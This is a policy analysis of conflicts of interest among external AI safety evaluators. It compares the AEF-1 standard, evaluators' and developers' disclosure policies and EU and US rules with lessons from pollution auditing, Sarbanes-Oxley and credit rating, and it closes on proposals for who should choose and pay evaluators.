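Disclosure can also make advice harder to reject. Turning down a recommendation just after the adviser has admitted a conflict of interest can seem like accusing the adviser of acting on it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, studied people's fear of giving that impression in four experiments, three with medical scenarios and one in which both sides had money at stake. Cain and Banker explain that people may follow advice they trust less because they don't want to give offence, and that the pressure eases if they can decline quietly or find another excuse.

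A newspaper reader can ignore an evaluator's report without upsetting anyone. Pressure to accept the report is more likely to affect an official who discusses a finding with the evaluator in person, or a researcher who may need a job or a reference from the people whose work they doubt. These readers should receive the disclosure in writing and form their view before meeting the evaluator.

### Which disclosures help which readers

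All these experiments involved medicine or laboratory games, so applying them to AI takes some judgement. They suggest that the public gains least from a bare statement of ties. The hospital patients learned the facts but did not act differently, and few people could make better use of a sentence about an evaluator's free tokens. Robertson found that disclosure helped laypeople when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, but that they were poor judges of when they needed one. A link beside the disclosure to a second evaluator's opinion of the same model would therefore help them more than a longer account of the tie.

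Journalists can use details that most other readers have little use for, because they don't have to estimate how likely it is that funding affected a result. They need names, dates and amounts to know whom to question and to notice when the same donor funds several evaluators. Epoch AI, for instance, explained OpenAI's full role in FrontierMath only after critics raised the matter online.

A regulator that learns of a tie could require a second evaluation or ask to see redacted evidence, rather than only doubting the report. John and colleagues suggest a similar step for journals, in which editors send papers with serious conflicts to an additional reviewer or an expert in methods. To respond this way, the regulator needs to know how large the tie is and whether the developer could edit or block the report. It also needs to set a rule in advance for which ties call for a second opinion, or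 its officials will be as uncertain as the journal's reviewers were.

Other evaluators mainly need to know how the work was done. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends that authors report their conflicts of interest and any procedures that reduced the risk of those conflicts affecting the trial. For AI evaluations, this could mean stating who chose the tests, how many attempts they made and whether someone without the conflict checked the conclusions. An expert can then judge where bias could have entered and rerun the doubtful parts if the developer allows it.

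Evaluators could also begin to provide the error rates missing from disclosure statements. If groups with different ties regularly tested the same models, as several did with OpenAI's o3, and published separate verdicts, readers could see whether the groups closest to a developer were more lenient. That would take years, because developers release few frontier models and nobody can be sure afterwards which ones were safe. But even a rough measure of leniency would be more useful than a description of the tie for judging how far to trust a favourable report.

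## The disclosure rules AI evaluators follow today

AI evaluators publish some of their ties to developers, mostly under voluntary rules: a shared standard called AEF-1, individual evaluators' own policies, and conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI set for outsiders to whom they give access. Legislators have placed binding duties on developers but very few on the people who evaluate them.

### What AEF-1 requires

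The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The drafters therefore knew the work well but also had an interest in rules they could easily meet.

Section 2.2 requires the evaluator to confirm that the system provider (the developer whose model is under test) did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. This rules out a developer's subsidiary but not an evaluator that depends on the developer for income. A customer that supplies a third of an evaluator's income does not control it in the ordinary sense, even if losing that customer would force the evaluator to lay off staff.

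Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Each evaluator writes its own, so two of them could treat the same shareholding differently, as two American universities can with the same consulting fee.

Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the particular evaluation. Evaluators also answer specific questions about staff who also work for the developer, shares in the developer held by a spouse, partner or dependant, and any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. They answer in a checklist, which they publish with their findings.

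The checklist improves on an ordinary disclosure statement because an evaluator with nothing to report has to write "No". Readers can then tell a denial from an omission, as the partners in Sah and Loewenstein's voluntary-disclosure group could.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, links to three early users of the standard: Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

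### Former jobs and future ones

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's employment question is far too narrow. It covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left OpenAI last month or has a job offer from the company can truthfully answer "No".

Scientific journals normally look further back. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, which treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months before submission. The standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers 36 months, and the Public Health Service rule covers 12.

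Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in September 2025, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, so all three disclosure periods would have covered the OpenAI job. Bak-Coleman found no mention of that job in the report's AEF-1 checklist, although Cunningham had written about the move on a personal website. Luke Hewitt's tie to OpenAI is older and comes from work on the GPT-4o system card, which the company published in August 2024. The *PNAS* rule would still cover that work in the summer of 2028, but a 12-month rule would have stopped covering it in 2025.

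One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment was in job talks with Anthropic, but METR could still truthfully record "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in the same assessment, and Bak-Coleman's account links to that disclosure. The gap in the checklist did little harm because readers who saw the disclosure knew about the talks. A less candid evaluator could have truthfully answered "No" without disclosing them.

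Defenders of AEF-1 can point to the general disclosure duty in section 2.4. An evaluator who is discussing a job with the company under evaluation plainly has a potential conflict, and should disclose those talks under that section even if no checklist question covers them. Bak-Coleman's complaint is about the specific questions, and METR's conduct suggests that at least one evaluator reads the general duty broadly.

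AEF-1 has both a general duty to disclose and a list of specific ties, which is a better design than HHS's general definition alone. But the list omits jobs held in the past few years and talks about future ones, two of the most common ties in a field where people often move between developers and evaluators. The Forum could fix this by adding a question about each, since people filling in forms tend to answer only what they are asked.

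Bak-Coleman also complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages, compared with about one for the medical editors' policy, and that its 39 references are almost all about AI. The length comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers the conditions under which an evaluator works. The complaint about the references is stronger, because medical journals settled on a look-back period long ago and the Forum could have copied it.

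### Rivals, relatives and donors

Section 2.2 covers control by the developer under test, but not by its competitors. Anthropic could control a group that evaluates OpenAI without breaching that section, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose the stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. The American heart associations close this gap for their guideline panels by treating ties to makers of competing products as relevant.

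Mowshowitz relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. For a company, such an approach is equivalent to an individual's job talks. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but Goodfire's owners now know roughly what OpenAI, which Goodfire is assessing, might pay them. Asking where staff currently work would not reveal the approach.

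Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of the conflicts of interest in the following hypothetical case. A brother and sister found an AI developer with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the developer, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. He writes a favourable report because he hopes to be hired and invited back.

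The story is contrived, but evaluators' real ties to friends and donors resemble parts of it.

HHS's worry about ambiguity is a reasonable objection to asking about friends, but it does not apply to siblings and parents, whom anyone can identify. It also does not apply to a spouse who works at a developer, and the spouse's salary may matter more to the household than a few shares. An evaluator cannot know what every small donor owns, but it could ask the few who provide most of its money.

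Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. No checklist could remove that hope, but evaluators can tell readers when they are negotiating for more work. Transluce did this when it announced its six-week pilot at OpenAI. It said the two organisations intended to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but had not settled the details. The pilot was due to run from early December into January, so Transluce may be writing its first report on OpenAI's safety tests while negotiating its access for the next assessment.

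### What the open letter adds

The Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people had signed it by then, all in a personal capacity. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and staff of Transluce and METR, which hoped to provide the embedded evaluators.

The letter's test of independence is stricter than section 2.2's. It says embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any payment that depends on what they find. The wording covers frontier companies in general, so a group that Anthropic controlled would fail even when evaluating OpenAI. A small stake without control, which may be all Anthropic has in Goodfire, would probably pass.

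Two further conditions address pressures that disclosure does not remove: companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they reach them. Companies should also limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to company boards.

On the day the Forum published the letter, Anthropic announced an evaluator that would struggle to meet the letter's test. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership with a consultancy that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. In December 2025 the two companies had formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, which looks like significant commercial business. Accenture earns money when its clients adopt AI, and a report that Claude was dangerous could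 make Claude harder to sell.

Accenture is much less financially dependent than Transluce, which gets nearly a third of its revenue from Anthropic's employees. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If Anthropic spent exactly $1 billion and paid it all to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Transluce would therefore fare worse than Accenture under a rule against financial dependence, but better under a rule against other business. A good disclosure rule would require both organisations to publish the relevant figures.

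According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged when it announced its deal with Accenture that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the firm directly.

The letter is a non-binding appeal. Its signatories acknowledge this, writing that such conditions should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

### The policies evaluators write for themselves

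Transluce last updated its policy on 3 November 2026. The policy is meant to satisfy section 2.3 of AEF-1 and applies to employees, board members and directly supervised contractors. Those who carry out or oversee an evaluation of a particular system must report potential conflicts, and Transluce may then remove them from the evaluation or scrutinize the work more closely. It always removes anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it.

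Transluce's policy doesn't include "significant financial interest" in its list of definitions, and it sets no dollar threshold, unlike the Public Health Service rule. Staff have to guess whether $3,000 of shares in a developer is significant, and readers can't tell what they decided. The ban on Transluce itself holding shares is much clearer because it applies to any amount.

Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees, which is more useful than just saying that such donors exist. But the figures cover whole financial years, so the November 2026 policy gives percentages for 2025. If an OpenAI employee made a very large gift in 2026, the report on the OpenAI pilot would have to mention that Transluce had received such funding, but not how much. Adding the amount received since the last annual figure would fill this gap.

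If Transluce took payment for an evaluation, its policy would require both Transluce and the developer to disclose the payment. The developer would have to do so even when using the report as evidence for a regulator or for its own internal governance. This rule is sensible because a regulator may see only the copy the developer provides. Transluce also discloses free computing power in the research that used it.

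METR relies more on its own judgement. It undertakes to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose in its reports any it has not mitigated, so readers may not hear about a conflict that METR thinks it has dealt with. The Public Health Service rule leaves a similar judgement to universities. METR may well judge these cases better than a university that wants to keep a grant, but outsiders cannot check. Publishing the conflict along with the remedy would be safer. For example, a report could state that a named evaluator once worked at OpenAI and had no part in the chapter about the company.

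METR bans donations from frontier developers' employees, and Apollo Research refuses payments that depend on the outcome. These policies go further than disclosure because they remove the financial ties.

### The conditions developers set

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists three uses of outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. An evaluator who confirms a safety claim for the public needs to be independent. A tie to the developer matters less for an evaluator who supplies expertise, a role closer to a consultant's, if everyone knows that is the role.

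Goodfire's work at OpenAI seems to be mostly consulting. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. But OpenAI announced the work alongside the assessments by METR, Apollo and Transluce. A disclosure form should state the purpose of an evaluation as well as the evaluator's ties, so that readers don't confuse consulting with assessment.

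Anthropic's criteria are strict about evaluators who own its shares or depend on it, but they do not cover investors it shares with an evaluator. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. Google and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic and also invested in Hugging Face in its 2023 funding round. Even if Hugging Face holds no Anthropic shares, it could have owners who would lose money if it wrote a damaging report.

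In September, OpenAI said it expects time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them and the right to ask for redactions, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The protocols it published in November include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times between roles. Cooling-off periods address the movement of staff, which AEF-1's employment question misses.

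OpenAI's screening of Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest will protect OpenAI better than it protects the public. The company has a strong reason to turn away someone with a stake in Anthropic, who might leak OpenAI's secrets or treat it unfairly. It has much less reason to turn away an evaluator who likes OpenAI and hopes to work there, but that conflict should worry readers more. OpenAI's staff do not make the final decision on the conditions of the pilot, because Transluce can take disputes to the company's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

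Under an unusual condition in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the pilot, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce has similarly promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. These disclosures may help readers more than a list of shareholdings, because they concern the evidence behind the particular report they are reading.

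### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the chapter, and Meta refused.

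The Code treats evaluators as independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and the developer does not control their conclusions. It does not specify how much income from the developer amounts to dependence, and a rival's investment or a friendship would not obviously count. The duties fall on the developer, so an evaluator does not have to publish a declaration. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory that ignored the Code would have to show compliance some other way.

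The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a report on a workshop its AI Office held on qualifications and independence. It is not binding, but it may influence how officials interpret the Code.

The AI Act sets binding disclosure rules for the Commission's own advisers, a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of any AI provider. Each expert must make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts. Outsiders the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf must meet the panel's criteria for independence. METR, for example, would have to meet those criteria if the Commission hired it to examine Claude, but not when it does so at Anthropic's invitation.

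The EU's Digital Services Act offers a stricter model. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for another 12. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Its report must include a declaration of interests. An AI evaluator who followed these rules would have to disclose or avoid several ties that no AEF-1 question covers.

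### American rules and the government institutes

Congress has not passed a law that defines an independent AI evaluator. The VET AI Act, a bill that Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have the government's standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside assessments. Under the bill's definition, an assessor must not share an owner with the developer, must be able to show financial independence from it, and must not employ anyone whom the developer also employs. The last requirement has the same weakness as AEF-1's question because it covers only people who hold both jobs at once.

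California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to state how far such evaluators were involved. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law as passed in 2025 did not define independence, so a developer could comply by reporting that a firm it partly owned had done the testing. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

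New York City already requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias. The rules exclude anyone who was ever involved in developing the tool, and anyone who has a job with the vendor or a direct financial interest in it at any point during the audit. If the same rules applied to frontier models, nobody who had ever contributed to GPT-4o could evaluate it.

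A strict definition of auditor independence, like the city's, is of no use when employers don't hire an auditor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider cannot tell which of the other 373 were breaking it.

Government evaluation institutes have so far issued guidance rather than rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July on behalf of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The UK AI Security Institute summarises a paper in which the Canadian institute says evaluators should publish the purpose and method of an evaluation as fully as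 possible while withholding dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons. Knowing the method helps other experts find bias, but it does not show them which evaluators are likely to be biased.

### Who checks the answers

An evaluator completes its own AEF-1 checklist, so a false "No" would probably go unnoticed until a critic discovered the truth. Bak-Coleman has done some checking, using personal websites, press releases and METR's own disclosures. This method can find former jobs and announced investments, which people have reasons to make public, but it would not find private shareholdings. The job talks at Anthropic became known because METR reported them.

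Voluntary rules also carry no legal penalty. An evaluator that broke AEF-1 might lose its reputation, but only if someone found out. A developer can withdraw access from an evaluator that breaches its conditions, but Anthropic, for example, would have little reason to punish an evaluator whose hidden tie had made it too lenient towards Anthropic. Where the law provides for fines, they fall on the developer, platform or employer, who may not know about the evaluator's private interests.

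In the table below, penalties are legal ones.

| Rule | Ties covered | Look-back and threshold | What the public learns | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Control by the developer; potential conflicts, with specific questions on jobs, shares and rival investors | Employment question covers current jobs only | Answers to the checklist | The evaluator | None |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Ownership, governance, other significant business, payment by result | No period or amount | Conflicts, methods and terms of access | Nobody named | None |
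| Transluce policy | Funding, jobs, financial interests, free computing power | "Significant" interests, with no figure; donors' jobs at the time of the gift | Yearly revenue shares; relevant funding with each report | Transluce | None |
| METR approach | Conflicts in assessments of companies | No period or amount in its public summary | Conflicts METR has not mitigated | METR | None |
| Anthropic criteria | Equity; financial and operational dependence | Equity of any value | The criteria | Anthropic | None |
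| OpenAI protocols | Conflicts of embedded assessors | Cooling-off periods | Terms that assessors describe | OpenAI | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Dependence on the developer; control by it | No period or amount | No declaration by the evaluator | AI Office | Developer may face fines under the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, expert panel | Ties to any AI provider | No period or amount | Each expert's declaration of interests | AI Office | No fine for the expert |
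| EU Digital Services Act | Other services, long tenure, payment by result | 12 months before and after; ten-year limit | Auditor's declaration of interests | European Commission | Fines for the platform |
| California frontier AI law | None defined | None | How far third parties took part | State attorney general | Up to $1 million for the developer |
| New York City hiring law | Work on the tool, jobs, financial interests | Past work on the tool counts without limit; jobs and money only during the audit | Summary of the audit | City agency | Fines for the employer |

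## What disclosure cannot fix: who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under most current rules, a developer can choose its own evaluator, pay for the work and decide whether to invite it back. An evaluator that discloses all of this still has the same reasons to please the developer. Someone other than the evaluator has to change the arrangement, and the best evidence on the effects of doing so comes from factories in western India.

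### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has made many of its most polluting plants submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and everyone involved knew it. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, but an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

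The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
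4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

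These averages also show that when an auditor under the old system reported a legal level of pollution, the report was right at most 66 per cent of the time. Under the new system, such reports were right up to 92 per cent of the time. Disclosure could at best have warned the regulator to expect the lower accuracy.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28 per cent. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and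 0.14 standard deviations, which is still worthwhile.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is a reason not to rely on an evaluator's good character, although inventing a pollution reading is much cruder than the biased judgement that critics suspect in AI evaluation.

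The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could pocket the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers if auditors were not randomly assigned.

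Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), four years later it had still not introduced independent on-site rechecks, the part most likely to catch a false reading. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment and forbid auditors to examine projects owned by a parent, sibling or child. But another clause in the rules still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns.

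### What AI evaluation could copy

Fixed fees from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A second group could also rerun a random sample of tests on the same saved version of a model. But while a reading from a chimney has a right answer, two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A bonus for accuracy might therefore reward evaluators for guessing what the second group would conclude.

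Random assignment is harder in AI because so few groups are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Specialised AI nonprofits and government institutes together probably employed only a few hundred people on frontier safety evaluation in January 2026 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

A lottery could still help if the few groups differ, because the developer could no longer choose the most lenient one. Suppose there are four qualified groups. The friendly evaluator from the earlier example passes 60 per cent of unsafe models, and the other three pass 20 per cent. A developer that always picks the friendly group will get 60 per cent of its unsafe models through. With a lottery, the figure falls to 30 per cent on average. But if all four groups share the friendly group's bias, it stays at 60 per cent with or without a lottery.

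Each assignment would have to last longer than a single test. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's affairs, and an embedded evaluator also needs that time.

AI evaluation also lacks Gujarat's power to compel participation. The state could close a plant that filed no audit and cut off its water and electricity. Even so, around 30 per cent of the plants in the study filed nothing in a given year, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been less likely to file. An AI developer that disliked the evaluator it drew could usually decline the evaluation, so a law or contract would have to bind it before the draw.

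### Financial auditing after Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron published both figures in early 2001, under a new disclosure rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so investors could have read about this conflict of interest months before the company collapsed that December.

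Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned several ties. Auditors may no longer keep a client's books or design its financial computer systems, and the partners in charge of an audit must leave it after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. The Act also moved the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

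The Act also created an inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, examines samples of their work and can punish them. Public companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so they cannot withhold money from an inspector they dislike. But each company still pays its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, and that Congress did not adopt the idea.

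The evidence is clearer for inspection than for the bans. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that admitted American inspectors and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that the more than 600 small audit firms that left the market after the reforms had tended to do worse work than the firms that stayed. Neither study isolates the effect of banning consulting, and earlier research had mixed results on whether consulting fees made audits worse.

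Inspection has not made auditing reliable. In 2023 the PCAOB's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits the staff reviewed, though the staff deliberately choose many risky audits. The PCAOB also had conflicts of interest. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. A body that inspected AI evaluators would recruit from a smaller pool of people and would need conflict-of-interest rules for its own staff.

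### Credit ratings with the same paying customers

Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. In 2006 Congress made registered agencies disclose their conflicts of interest and their past performance, but barred the SEC from regulating how they reached a rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The SEC's detailed rules took effect only in 2007, so this failure is not a fair test of disclosure, but it does show how badly ratings can go wrong in a market where everyone knows who pays.

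Comparisons between credit rating agencies are more informative. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) studied India, where agencies had to disclose what clients paid them for other services. These disclosures let researchers detect bias but did not prevent it. Agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought such services, and those companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating.

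The United States nearly tried something closer to the Gujarat reform. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would choose which agency gave a complex security its first rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced the board with an SEC study. The SEC reported in 2012, and issuers kept choosing their agencies.

There is thus evidence from auditing that inspection helps, and from credit rating that bias can survive disclosure. In both professions, clients continued to pay for the work. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so the main evidence on what ending that arrangement can achieve still comes from Gujarat.

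### Proposals for AI

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68 per cent of them internally. A small set of donors, companies and governments funded the outside work, and some of the outside evaluators received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

The main proposals differ in who would control the evaluator:

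| Proposal | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled assessment fund | The fund | Developers, with some donations | Presumably the fund | Developers could capture or starve it |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Presumably the clearinghouse | Developers could stay out, and politicians could interfere |
| Accreditation alone | The developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | The developer; the accreditor can also withdraw approval | The client stays in charge |
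| Assurance levels 1 and 2 | Usually the developer | The developer may pay | Usually the developer | The strictest payment rule does not apply |
| Assurance levels 3 and 4 | Independent selection at level 4 | Someone other than the developer | Not settled | Hard or impossible to carry out so far |
| Government evaluator | The law or an agency | Taxpayers, or a compulsory fee | The government | Too few staff, and political pressure |

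Koivula and Tlaie want each leading developer to contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a pooled fund. They estimate this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a serious audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several. The number of audits would probably be limited by a shortage of qualified people before it was limited by money.

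A voluntary pool can still be captured. The developer with the largest budget would contribute about five times as much as the one with the smallest, and could threaten to leave after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should start the fund, although an independent nonprofit would run it. A compulsory fee like the PCAOB's would deal with the threat to leave, but an evaluator in a dispute with the fund might still have few other sources of money.

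An evaluator can also refuse developers' money without pooled funding. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including DeepMind. This works as long as donors give enough. Miles Brundage of AVERI has mentioned pooled industry funding as a possible way to pay for auditing on a larger scale.

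The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by an opt-in industry fee. This comes closest to the Gujarat model. The opt-in is its weak point, because the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. The memo also argues for private auditors under federal oversight, on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But a president who could pressure an agency might also pressure the clearinghouse, which would decide who audits each developer.

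**Accreditation.** Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate for auditors, extra ones for specialities such as biosecurity, and a body modelled on the PCAOB with the power to withdraw them. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, promotes a related system of licensed verification organisations in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the fear of losing it may restrain the rest. But Gujarat's auditors had certificates when they invented their readings, so accreditation is not enough by itself. To reduce capture, Brundage and colleagues want several governments to appoint the oversight body's board, with many of its members coming from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

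The same paper assigns audits assurance levels based on how much confidence they justify. At level 1, an auditor spends weeks on one system, relies heavily on what the company says and makes ordinary conflict disclosures. A level 2 audit lasts months and adds waiting periods between jobs, limits on how much the auditor can depend on any one client, and published terms. At level 3, the auditor has access to almost everything for several years, someone other than the developer must pay, and an oversight body reads the unredacted report. Level 4 adds independently selected teams and aims to catch deception even by a determined company.

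The paper sensibly ties stricter independence to greater confidence, but it recommends only levels 1 and 2 for now, and at those levels a developer may still pay its evaluator. It leaves the choice of payment model to further research and calls for progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic's September deal with Accenture still relies on direct payment. Many contributors to the paper work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a larger audit market and would have to follow its rules.

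There are only about five frontier developers, so a government could examine them all itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a framework that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. It also found a weakness in the framework, because the centre could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A government that wanted weak oversight could get it by keeping the centre short of staff.

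Nuclear power offers a stronger model, and Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedded AI evaluators borrows from it. The US regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants and recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry. A plant cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. The regulator also limits how long inspectors stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the people there. Industry money compromises independence far less when it is a compulsory fee and the regulator appoints the inspectors.

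However, governments have their own interests. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, and a government that buys a developer's models may not want to hear that they are dangerous. Public money may not cover everything either. The EU's scientific panel of 60 experts can trigger an investigation of a model, but according to The Next Web (2026), nobody has settled who would pay for the computing power. In the only large example so far, the company under investigation paid.

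### Making access harder to withdraw

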